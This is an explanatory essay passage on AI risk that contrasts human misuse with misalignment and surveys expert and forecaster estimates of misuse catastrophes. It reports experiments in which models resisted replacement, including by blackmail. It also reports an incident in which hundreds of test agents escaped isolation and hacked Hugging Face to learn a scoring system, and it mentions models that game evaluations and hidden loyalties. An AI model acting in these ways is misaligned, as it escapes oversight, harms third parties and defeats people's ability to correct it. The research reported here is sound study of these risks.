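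Altman also warned that anyone who claimed to be the only trustworthy steward of AI could use that belief "to justify almost anything else" (Legit.ng, *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence*, 2026). Somebody could realistically come to misuse AI this way without thinking of themselves as malicious. A company or government that sincerely feared what its rivals would do might conclude that it had to take control before they did.

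Altman has a stake in the issue because he runs one of the few companies that could do what he described, and his warning doesn't bind OpenAI to anything. He said that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and he called for governments that answer to the public to help shape them (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026)). But elected governments could also seize power, since sitting leaders have staged coups before.

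The United States opposed a global regulator at the same meeting. In his speech to the General Assembly the day before, President Trump had rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’*. Caplan would share some of that suspicion, but because he thinks turning to world government for protection from global catastrophes could lead to totalitarianism. His objection to a single authority with power over everyone has much less force against agreements between independent states to test AI models or report accidents, because each state would remain free to resist the others.

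## How does misuse differ from an AI system pursuing goals of its own?

Misuse differs from misalignment in whether the harmful aim comes from a person or from the AI system itself. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the dominant textbook in the field, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig observe that almost any technology can do harm in the wrong hands, but with AI "the wrong hands might belong to the technology itself".

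Russell and Norvig treat the two dangers separately. They give a paragraph or two to the use of AI for undesirable ends and three and a half pages to the possibility of AI ending the human race, according to *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute that studies how to control advanced AI. They describe three ways an AI system could cause a disaster by itself. It might misread its situation, as when a missile defence system detects an attack that isn't happening and launches a counterattack that kills billions. Its designers might give it the wrong goal. If they told a powerful system to minimise human suffering, it might conclude that people will always find some way to suffer, and kill everyone. Or a system that learns might develop behaviour that nobody planned, which Russell and Norvig consider the most serious of the three and the only one unique to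 AI.

The example about suffering resembles R. N. Smart's "benevolent world-exploder". Killing everyone to end suffering would be misuse if a person did it deliberately, and misalignment if a machine did it because well-meaning programmers had worded its goal carelessly. The missile defence error is neither, because the system has the aim its designers gave it but is wrong about the facts.

### Does an AI system need to want anything?

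A misaligned system could harm people without being conscious, hating them or rebelling against them. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested that a program designed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. The program would harm people because they were using resources it needed, not because harming them was its goal.

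The computer scientist Yann LeCun replies to such scenarios that even a superintelligent machine would have no desire to preserve itself unless somebody programmed it to. But Minsky's program would have a reason to stay on even without that desire, because it can't finish the proof if people switch it off. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether real systems will pursue their tasks so single-mindedly. Russell was unsure about the language models of the time, telling CNN (2023), "we don't know if they have their own internal goals that they've learned".

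Misuse is a danger whether or not AI systems have goals of their own, because the harmful aims can come from the user, such as a terrorist. Solving misalignment would therefore not prevent misuse. Russell has called for rebuilding AI on a different foundation so that people can be sure of controlling it, but CNN pointed out that this would not keep AI away from people who want to do harm.

### The two risks compared

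| | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the harmful aim | A person, group or state | The system, usually because of flawed training or instructions |
| Effect of an obedient system | Makes things worse, because it also obeys attackers | Makes things better, because people can correct it or switch it off |
| Main evidence | The record of terrorism, crime and war, and tests of how much AI helps people | Tests of how models behave under pressure, and incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions |
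| Who or what must be stopped | The malicious actor | The system and all its copies |
| Remedies | Limits on access, trained refusal, policing, deterrence | Better training, inspection of the model, close monitoring, reliable means of shutting it down |

Deterrence works on many people and most governments because they have something to lose. It is hard to see how the threat of prison could deter an AI system. But developers can copy a model, test it in the same situation a thousand times and retrain it if they dislike the result, which the police cannot do with a suspected terrorist.

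Historians can study in detail past attempts at misuse, such as Aum Shinrikyo's failures. Misaligned AI has no comparable history, so researchers rely heavily on experiments, which are becoming harder to trust. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) says that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

The risks also add up differently. A million users make more or less separate decisions, but copies of an AI model share the same parameters, so a flaw in one copy is probably in all of them. Imagine 1,000 copies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning against its users. If these chances were independent, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one copy turned, but hardly any chance that more than five did. If a single shared flaw determined whether they turned, there would be a 1 in 1,000 chance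 that all of them did at once, and otherwise none would. On average, one copy turns in both cases. But a society could probably deal with one rogue copy, so a rare shared flaw might be much more dangerous than frequent separate ones.

### Should an AI system do as it is told?

An AI system that does whatever anyone asks is easy to correct, but it will help an attacker as readily as it helps a doctor. A system that uses its own judgement to refuse harmful requests is less useful to attackers, but if its judgement is bad, it may also resist the people trying to fix it.

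Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, looked for this trade-off in experiments. They used a training method called Constitutional AI, in which a written list of principles takes the place of much human feedback. A model first answers a question without restraint. A second model criticises the answer in the light of the principles and rewrites it, and the researchers then train the target model on the rewritten answers. They compared three lists of principles:

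- The "Generic" list asked for a helpful and harmless assistant, much like the ones that companies sell.
- The "Virtuous" list drew on Aristotle's account of how a rational being flourishes. It encouraged honesty, justice and moderation, but also independence, dignity and the pursuit of excellence.
- The "Subordinate" list drew on Aristotle's notorious account of the "natural slave". It taught the model to accept goals set by humans, along with obedience and care for humanity.

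The researchers began with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, and repeated their main tests on two larger ones. To measure resistance to ordinary misuse, they used HarmBench, a standard collection of requests for help with things such as weapons, cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. Before safety training, Mistral-7B gave unsafe answers to 96 per cent of these requests. The researchers also asked the models to agree or disagree with 779 statements on topics such as gaining power, escaping supervision and standing up to human authorities. Before safety training, Mistral-7B gave the worrying answer 64.7 per cent of the time.

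All three kinds of training made the model safer on HarmBench, but they had different side effects. The Subordinate models were by far the least likely to endorse power or independence, but they complied with harmful requests more often than the others. The Virtuous models refused harmful requests about as reliably as the Generic ones, but gave the most worrying answers about power and independence. Further training of the Subordinate kind made a finished Generic model more submissive and more likely to comply with harmful requests. Further training of the Virtuous kind made it less submissive, and it resisted harmful requests as well as before or better.

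Models do not always act on the opinions they express, so Del Pinal and colleagues also put the larger models in simulated jobs. In one test, a model working as an office assistant learned from staff emails that managers planned to replace it, change its goals or make it ask for approval. Across 240 such scenarios, the Virtuous models acted against the managers' decision more often than the Subordinate ones. In 50 others, a second AI model played somebody with plausible authority who pressed the assistant to give up a power it held, and the Virtuous models again resisted more. But they were safer than the Subordinate models when the simulated job involved pressure to do something harmful.

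Del Pinal and colleagues think these results reflect a general principle that a system which complies with human authorities even against its own judgement is more likely to comply when one of them, or somebody in a similar position, wants to do harm. They imagine an official who orders a powerful AI to make biological weapons and spread lies that will start a war. They expect a Virtuous system to refuse and a Subordinate one to be much easier to misuse, but they have not yet tested such requests directly.

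The paper's title claims more than the experiments establish. The office test counted a model as acting against the managers' decision whether it blackmailed them or only asked them to reconsider. Most employers would tolerate a request to reconsider but would report blackmail to the police. Del Pinal and colleagues also say that they did not measure such a system's ultimate goals. They say that a virtuous superintelligence might let people flourish, but that people would no longer be the ones to decide.

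The Generic models' results weaken the idea of a forced choice. These models refused harmful requests about as well as the Virtuous models did and showed less desire for power, so the Virtuous models' independence seems to have added little protection against misuse. A system can also refuse a task without resisting correction. Just as a soldier who won't shoot civilians can still hand over his rifle when his commander dismisses him, a system could decline to help design a weapon and still let its developers retrain it or switch it off.

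This arrangement depends on the developers. If they can retrain the system to make it safer, they can also retrain it to stop refusing, and so can a government that takes over the company or a thief who copies the parameters. A system that nobody can retrain avoids this danger, but any mistake in its values is permanent. As a compromise, a company could require several independent people to approve any change, which would make misuse harder but also slow urgent repairs.

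An obedient system must also have some rule about whose orders to follow. If it obeyed every user, it would be useful to terrorists and criminals. If it obeyed only the head of a government, it would be useful for a coup. A plotter could also make it useful for a coup by giving it a hidden loyalty. The system would then seem misaligned to the army using it, even though it was perfectly obeying the person who planted the loyalty.

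### Harm that nobody intends

Misuse and misalignment don't cover everything that could go wrong with AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) describes how analysts had come to divide the dangers into misuse and accidents. Misuse occurs when people use AI unethically, most clearly when they act from malice. Accidents are harms from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings and crashes. Misalignment would fall under accidents, although a system that keeps pursuing the wrong aim and works around obstacles is very different from a car that fails to detect a pedestrian.

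Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, either a person misusing the technology or a system failing. They propose adding a structural perspective, which examines how technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, but their interlocking timetables meant that governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this helped turn a crisis into a general war.

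AI might have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence by making missile submarines easier to track. This could create Bostrom's "safe first strike" problem even if AI played no part in the war itself. Replacing a leader with a calmer one might not help much, because the new leader would have the same reason to fear losing the ability to retaliate. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such a situation to an avalanche, where asking why the slope had become so steep is more useful than finding the skier who set it off.

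Structural pressures can also contribute to what looks like a simple accident. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. People first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected her in time for an emergency stop. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that frequent braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Better engineering alone would not have removed that pressure.

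The same reasoning applies to misuse. Attackers who break into hospitals and power companies often exploit old systems that managers have put off replacing, usually to save money. A prosecutor would be right to blame the attacker, but imprisoning one attacker leaves those systems vulnerable to the next.

Structural explanations can be too easy to give, because nearly every decision is made under some pressure. Competition doesn't explain why Aum Shinrikyo wanted the world to end while thousands of other religious groups did not. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible the nuclear scenario is, and they offer their structural perspective as an addition to the misuse and accident perspectives. Used that way, it helps by suggesting remedies, such as liability laws and treaties, that someone looking only for culprits and software faults would miss.

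Bengio and colleagues use a different set of three categories. Malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control, where misalignment belongs. Systemic risks are effects of widespread use, and the two they examine are damage to the labour market and to people's ability to think and decide for themselves. The table applies both schemes to some of the dangers already discussed.

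| Danger | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses AI to help make a pathogen | Misuse | Malicious use |
| A warning system reports missiles that don't exist | Accident | Malfunction (reliability) |
| An AI agent escapes its developers' control | Accident | Malfunction (loss of control) |
| Fear of a first strike grows because AI can track submarines | Structure | No chapter of its own |
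| A president uses AI to abolish elections | Misuse | Malicious use, but no chapter of its own |

*TASRA* (2023) sorts the harms that AI could do to whole societies into six types. One type covers harm for which no single institution is mainly responsible, and the other five depend on what the technology's creators wanted and whether the technology serves their wishes. This can distinguish cases that look the same to the victims. The consultant who used Claude to build a surveillance system in Mali was using a general product that its developer wanted to keep away from such work, so the developer has a reason to help stop the misuse. A government that trained its own model for spying would have no such reason, because it would have intended harm from the start.

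The same capabilities can be dangerous in both cases. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, lists abilities such as hacking, deception, persuasion and acquiring weapons, and notes that each could cause large-scale harm if people used it, if a misaligned system used it or if a system failed. A test showing that a model can break into a protected network is therefore equally relevant to misuse and misalignment, because it measures what the model can do, whether the harmful aim comes from a user or from the model itself.

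### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents probably broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, during a test of their hacking ability. No human had ordered the attack. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

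In August 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published a separate account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some tasks in the test were faulty, and the agents could not complete them without cheating. METR's investigators thought the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

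This fits misalignment better than misuse. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, but only within the test, and they pursued an aim the company had not intended. The aim was mundane. As far as METR could tell, the agents were trying to understand a scoring system, much as Minsky's program was trying to prove a theorem, and they used another company's computers to do it.

The incident was an accident in the sense that OpenAI had built the agents to attack computers and they attacked the wrong ones. But the agents also adapted. They shared information, and hundreds of them worked on the same unauthorised project. More than half of the group took part, as one would expect if copies of a model share the same tendencies, though their messages to each other may also have drawn in agents that would not have acted alone.

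The word "accident" can also make the people responsible sound blameless. An organisation that takes too little care with a dangerous system is negligent, even if it never wished anyone harm. Negligence is not misuse in the sense used here, because accepting a risk of harm differs from accepting the harm itself in pursuit of an aim. The distinction is less clear when the risk is high. If a company released an agent when it was almost certain that the agent would attack hospitals, it could hardly claim to have accepted only a risk.

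### ChaosGPT and other mixed cases

In April 2023 an anonymous person set up an AI agent called ChaosGPT and gave it goals that included destroying humanity, dominating the world and becoming immortal. The agent was a version of Auto-GPT, a free program that let OpenAI's language models plan and carry out multi-step tasks. It searched the web for the most destructive weapons, identified the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet hydrogen bomb tested in 1961, and posted about it on Twitter. It also tried to recruit another AI agent, which declined. Nobody was harmed, and the project may have been a joke.

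ChaosGPT's instructions make it a clear example of attempted misuse, since the system pursued the aim its user had typed in rather than an unintended one. It failed because the models of 2023 were bad at long tasks and because it couldn't get a hydrogen bomb by posting messages. The same instructions would be more worrying if someone gave them to an agent that could take over a well-protected network without human help, as the best models can now do in tests.

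A far more capable agent with ChaosGPT's goals might not fit neatly into either category. Suppose it copied itself to computers around the world and carried on after its user was arrested. The case would have begun as misuse, because a person gave the agent its goals. But arresting that person would no longer stop the attack, and the authorities would need the same tools as they would against a misaligned system.

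In other cases the person and the system might each cause part of the harm. An extortionist could order an agent to lock one company's files, and the agent might also attack several hospitals because they used the same supplier. The attack on the company would be misuse, while the attacks on the hospitals would be misalignment if the extortionist had neither wanted nor expected them. The NotPetya malware also spread far beyond Ukraine, but it followed fixed rules, whereas an AI agent can choose new targets as it goes.

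### How each danger can increase the other

People who fear misuse by an enemy may take greater risks with their own systems. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) warns that companies, governments and armed forces might feel compelled to use AI widely and cut back on expensive human checks, because those that didn't would fall behind. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence quoted by Zwetsloot and Dafoe, similarly thought the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and left it at a disadvantage. An army that hands decisions to AI for this reason may not have time to notice the system's mistakes.

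Malicious actors are also likely to be careless developers. A criminal who removes a model's safeguards to commit fraud has no reason to check whether people can still correct it. If someone steals a model, the original developer can't monitor it, repair it or turn it off. An attacker who wanted only money could therefore release a system that did much more damage than planned.

A misaligned system could also make use of malicious people. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* describes systems that might win people's trust, obtain money, influence important decision-makers and form alliances with humans and other AI systems. Human help could matter a great deal because a program cannot do physical work on its own. If it wanted a pathogen, somebody would have to do the laboratory work and face the practical difficulties that defeated Aum Shinrikyo. The system might deceive an ordinary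 scientist into helping, but it would not need to deceive an apocalyptic group. The group and the system would each supply what the other lacked, even if their goals differed.

There is no known case of this scenario. Safety tests link the two risks more immediately. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its developer may underestimate what it can do and release it with weak safeguards. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed in this way. Malicious users who later found the right prompts could then use abilities that the developer did not know about.

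Measures against one danger can hinder measures against the other. Open-weight models are easier to misuse, but independent researchers can look inside them for hidden aims. Keeping a model's weights secret makes it harder to misuse and harder for those researchers to inspect, and leaves a few insiders in control of it.

Other defences work regardless of who is behind an attack. A company that fixes a software flaw closes it to both criminals and rogue agents, and a laboratory supplier that checks its customers can turn away a cult or someone acting for an AI system. These defences also don't require the victim to identify the attacker first. Hugging Face reported its break-in before OpenAI worked out that no human was behind it.

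## How likely is a catastrophe from misuse?

Nobody can say with confidence how likely a catastrophe from misuse is. The most careful estimates concern a man-made epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. In one study, the median expert put the chance of such an epidemic at 0.3 per cent a year, or 1.5 per cent if AI reached a certain level of skill. Forecasters disagree widely even about an event of that size, and estimates for the devastation of civilization rest on much less evidence.

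### Why there is nothing to count

Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires by counting past fires, but nobody has yet used AI to kill a million people, and a count of zero is consistent with almost any level of risk. By the usual statistical convention, analysts reject a yearly risk only if it would have made the actual record less than 5 per cent likely. People have used chatbots widely for about four years without a catastrophe, which by this standard rules out only a yearly risk above 53 per cent.

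A longer record helps in estimating the risk if conditions have stayed the same. As far as anyone knows, no biological attack has killed a million people in the eight decades since the Second World War, which rules out a constant yearly risk of such an attack above about 3.7 per cent. But people who worry about AI expect the coming decades to differ from past ones.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts have not yet thought of many of the possible harms from frontier models, so nobody can list the events that need a probability. They also warn of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience, named after the Roman poet who remarked that a man takes the largest river he has seen for the largest there is. They propose systematically generating and refining catastrophe scenarios and combining these with quantitative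 estimates.

Researchers can't calculate the probability of such a catastrophe from past frequency, so they have surveyed experts, recruited skilled forecasters, estimated how likely each step of an attack is, and checked whether the worst outcomes are physically possible.

### What 272 experts expect by 2030

The threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). This survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk within their expertise, they estimated the chances of five levels of harm between 2025 and 2030.

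The category closest to misuse was "weapons and cyberattacks". On average, the experts gave it a 21 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within the five years if organisations and governments took no new precautions (95 per cent confidence interval: 15.1 to 27.5), and a 12 per cent chance if they took "pragmatic" precautions. For the concentration of power and wealth through AI, the averages were 18 per cent without new precautions and 11 per cent with pragmatic ones.

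These numbers are less alarming than they sound, because an event could count as a catastrophe without killing anyone. A financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough, and about ten attacks as costly as NotPetya would cause roughly that much damage. The experts could also count harms not measured in money, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. Someone who answered 20 per cent may have been thinking of expensive hacking, while someone else may have been thinking of a pandemic.

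The format may also have raised the figures, because people who have to divide their confidence among five boxes tend to put some in each. Even with precautions, all 24 risks, including the loss of privacy, received at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of belief, not as calibrated frequencies, and warn readers not to add the risks together, since one disaster could belong to several categories.

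Other surveys measure worry instead of probability. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by 80,000 Hours, 73 per cent of the 1,345 people asked had "substantial" or "extreme" concern that AI would let dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. A respondent could have chosen "extreme" because they thought the outcome was likely, or because they thought it was unlikely but terrible.

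### Forecasts of a man-made epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies how to make forecasts more accurate, asked a narrower question in 2025. How likely is it that people will cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000? It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. The participants then said how their answers would change under different assumptions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

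| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a living virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI and checks on sales of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

If the annual risk stayed at 0.3 per cent, the chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade would be about 3 per cent, compared with about 14 per cent if it stayed at 1.5 per cent. The experts therefore thought that AI could greatly increase the risk and that precautions could remove most of that increase.

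Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Taken literally, the table would then give a risk of 1.5 per cent. That figure depends on the experts' guess about how a test score would relate to epidemics, and the laboratory trial of beginners soon gave forecasters a reason to doubt that link.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The forecasters first put the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage at a median of 0.3 per cent, although o3 had passed the virology test months earlier. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning that AI had not significantly helped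 the beginners in the trial. Of these, 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them, and the median fell to 0.2 per cent.

The virologists had made the least accurate predictions about the trial. Their median prediction was that 40 per cent of the beginners with AI would complete the core tasks. The superforecasters' median was 16 per cent, and about 5 per cent actually did. There were only 17 virologists, so this could partly be chance, but doing laboratory work is also a different skill from predicting how well beginners will do it.

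If a new trial found that 25 per cent of beginners succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, the forecasters' median estimate of the probability of the outbreak would rise to 0.7 per cent. But they predicted that only 7 per cent of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030.

The forecasters' estimates varied widely around the medians. Before the trial results came out, a quarter of the forecasters put the chance of an outbreak at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times as high. The range narrowed after they had seen the results and one another's answers. The estimates cover all human-caused outbreaks, including laboratory accidents, so only part of each estimate concerns misuse.

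### Building an estimate from its steps

An analyst can also estimate the risk by multiplying estimates of how many people might attempt an attack, what share of them could make a pathogen and how often a release would start an epidemic. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, does this for lone attackers, using past cases, expert opinion and comparable events. It estimates a 0.15 per cent chance per year that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. The estimate rises to 1.0 per cent if AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a fairly complex pathogen, and also helps them plan the attack.

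The increase is 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing that by the added risk of 0.85 percentage points gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Most epidemics could be much smaller than that if a few were extremely large.

This method lets critics see which number they disagree with. Someone who thinks the result of the trial with beginners also applies to graduates would put the increase in skill near zero, which would remove most of the estimated added risk. But nobody has published a comparable trial with graduates.

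### Estimates for the whole century

The Forecasting Research Institute's first large project was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part between June and October 2022. In the results, which the institute published in 2023, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that some catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9 per cent. For human extinction, the figures were 6 and 1 per cent. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with little effect.

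Both groups considered biological threats less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or extinction. Their estimates for AI covered all causes, including misalignment, so they aren't estimates of the risk from misuse alone. The participants finished just before the release of ChatGPT, so the tournament mainly records what informed people thought in 2022.

The philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known estimates by an individual in *The Precipice* (2020). They cover existential catastrophe within the next hundred years, so a disaster from which humanity recovered would not count. He put the total risk at 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human values, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. 80,000 Hours also highlights his estimate of 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers of human origin.

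Ord gives no separate estimate for the misuse of AI. A pandemic that someone made with AI's help would fall under engineered pandemics, and an entirely new weapon would fall under unforeseen dangers. He reached his numbers by weighing what he had read, not by calculation, and cautioned that each could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three. The numbers show which risks one well-informed person thinks are most important, but they contain little reasoning for someone who disagrees to dispute.

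### Is extinction physically possible?

The three RAND researchers who studied AI and extinction distrusted such figures, so they asked only whether AI could succeed in killing everyone. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team set out to test the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

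The team judged that even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, some people would survive the blasts, the fallout and the cold that followed. It considered pathogens a more plausible threat. One that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Several pathogens together might kill nearly everyone they reached, but to cause extinction, someone would still have to find the communities that had cut themselves off. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, but very large industrial releases of much stronger greenhouse gases could, if whoever was responsible escaped notice for long enough.

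Vermeer lists four things AI would need to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to win human help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. In a misuse case, people could supply the aim and much of the help. They would be less able than AI to continue after a collapse, because they would depend on the same food, power and medicine as everyone else. Human attackers alone might therefore cause a collapse but be unable to complete an extinction.

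The study contains little information about how likely these scenarios are. A scenario can be possible but have only a one in a billion chance of happening.

### The bet between Rees and Pinker

Martin Rees bet that a single act of bioterror or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting before the end of 2020. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker accepted the bet in 2017. The stake was $400, according to Long Now's *12 long bets and predictions about 02020*, and the winner's money was to go to charity.

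The two men explained their reasoning in a joint New Statesman article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021). Pinker argued that an extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened is unlikely to happen. He said that few people want senseless destruction, and only a fraction of those have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a pathogen. He also thought that public debate favors pessimists because they seem serious, while optimists seem complacent. Rees replied that rare extreme events make up most of the total risk, so years of steady progress can mislead people, much as years of small gains mislead investors before a crash. Complex plots usually fail, as Pinker said, but a single success could be catastrophic.

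Then Covid-19 killed far more people than the bet required. A natural pandemic didn't count, but one caused by a laboratory accident would have counted as "bioerror". In January 2021, most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. But he and Rees immediately agreed to wait for better evidence, and a few months later they wrote that the bet might never be settled.

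Members of an advisory group to the World Health Organization wrote in *Nature* in 2026 that most of the peer-reviewed evidence points to an animal origin. According to the text reproduced by UNMC, a medical university in Nebraska, they added that nobody can be certain until they receive the further information they have requested. The American government blames a Chinese laboratory. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) reports that a senator and the former official Anthony Fauci were still arguing about the origin at a hearing that July. The science writer Matt Ridley expected Rees to be the one who paid, but thought this would be the wrong result.

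Rees and Pinker agreed on the number of casualties, the period and the stake for their bet, and both behaved fairly. They still could not tell who had won, because the outcome depended on the cause of the outbreak as well as its size. Forecasts about AI misuse are hard to settle for the same reason. After an attack, investigators would have to establish that a person intended it and that AI made a real difference, and the attacker might destroy the evidence of both.

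### Nine predictions about the first major attack

The Belfer Center paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, published on 15 October 2026, forecasts how the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack will happen, and ends with nine predictions and two imagined scenarios. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) quotes Casper defining a major event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds come from laws on frontier AI and are far below a million deaths. Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway would probably have met them if AI had been involved.

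Casper described two of the expectations in the interview. The first is that the harm will come from a biological, chemical or cyber attack, because companies and governments mainly test for these dangers. That would prove wrong if AI first helped terrorists kill 50 people with guns or ordinary explosives, which Ryan Brobst thinks is more likely. A defender could reply that the paper concerns only the three kinds of attack, so whether the expectation failed would depend on how it was worded.

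The second expectation is that the attackers will use either an open-weight model or a closed model (one that its developer runs and controls) with poor safeguards. An attack through a closed model with the full range of safeguards would refute this. But after an attack, people will be tempted to call the model poorly safeguarded simply because it helped the attackers. For the test to be fair, someone independent would have to grade the main models' safeguards before any attack.

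Both predictions describe the first major attack but don't give the probability of one, so a decade without such an attack wouldn't test them. Casper said that "something's eventually going to happen", which can't be disproved because it has no deadline. He saw credible risks within months or a year or two, if not already, but declined to name a date. He did think open-weight models might match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. Evaluators can check this prediction within weeks of that date.

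### Why sceptics expect lower numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the broadest sceptical argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because inventing a method is much quicker than turning it into products and getting organisations to change how they work. They distinguish what a model can do in a test from the power that anyone gains by using it. They have since defended the thesis and stressed that "normal" does not mean trivial.

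They also reject most numerical estimates of AI catastrophe. In an essay of July 2024, they argued that a forecaster needs either a set of similar past events or a well-tested theory, such as the physics that predicts an asteroid's path. AI catastrophe has neither, so a figure of 1 or 10 per cent expresses only a feeling. This objection applies fully to estimates of extinction but less to estimates of man-made epidemics, because laboratory accidents, past biological weapons programmes and trials with volunteers supply some relevant evidence.

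The sceptics' argument about slow adoption fits hospitals and armies better than terrorists, who can start using a chatbot right away. The physical work is what slows terrorists down, and the sceptics' case is strongest on that point.

Other sceptics point out that a catastrophe requires many things to go wrong in sequence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides the path into five questions: what starts the failure, what spreads it, which barriers might contain it, how the survivors and their institutions would fare, and what would make recovery permanently impossible. Each question needs its own evidence. Studies of power grids, for example, show that failures can spread from one system to another, but not that people could never rebuild. If each of the five steps had a 50 per cent chance of happening, independently of the others, the chance of all five would be about 3 per cent, and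 a sixth such step would halve that.

Terrorists prefer cheap and reliable tools, as the Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* also stresses, and this preference too supports low estimates. Chatbots are cheap and reliable, but the most destructive weapons they might help to build are not. This would explain why terrorists can use AI heavily without causing a catastrophe. Boko Haram has relied on AI since 2023, according to interviews with 27 former members described in Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that four leading chatbots had given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks. Yet no known case has reached the scale that AI companies and MI5 warn about.

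### When one advance helps with every step

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the right answer only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. A group that has managed the hardest laboratory work is probably well organised, and so more likely than an average group to manage the rest. A capable AI model could also help with several steps.

The chance of completing every step of an attack can be much higher when the steps depend on the same unknown than when they are independent. For example, an attack might have five steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success if AI turns out to be very useful to attackers and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't. If the two possibilities are equally likely, each step considered alone has a 50 per cent chance. But the chance of completing all five is about 30 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent if the steps were independent.

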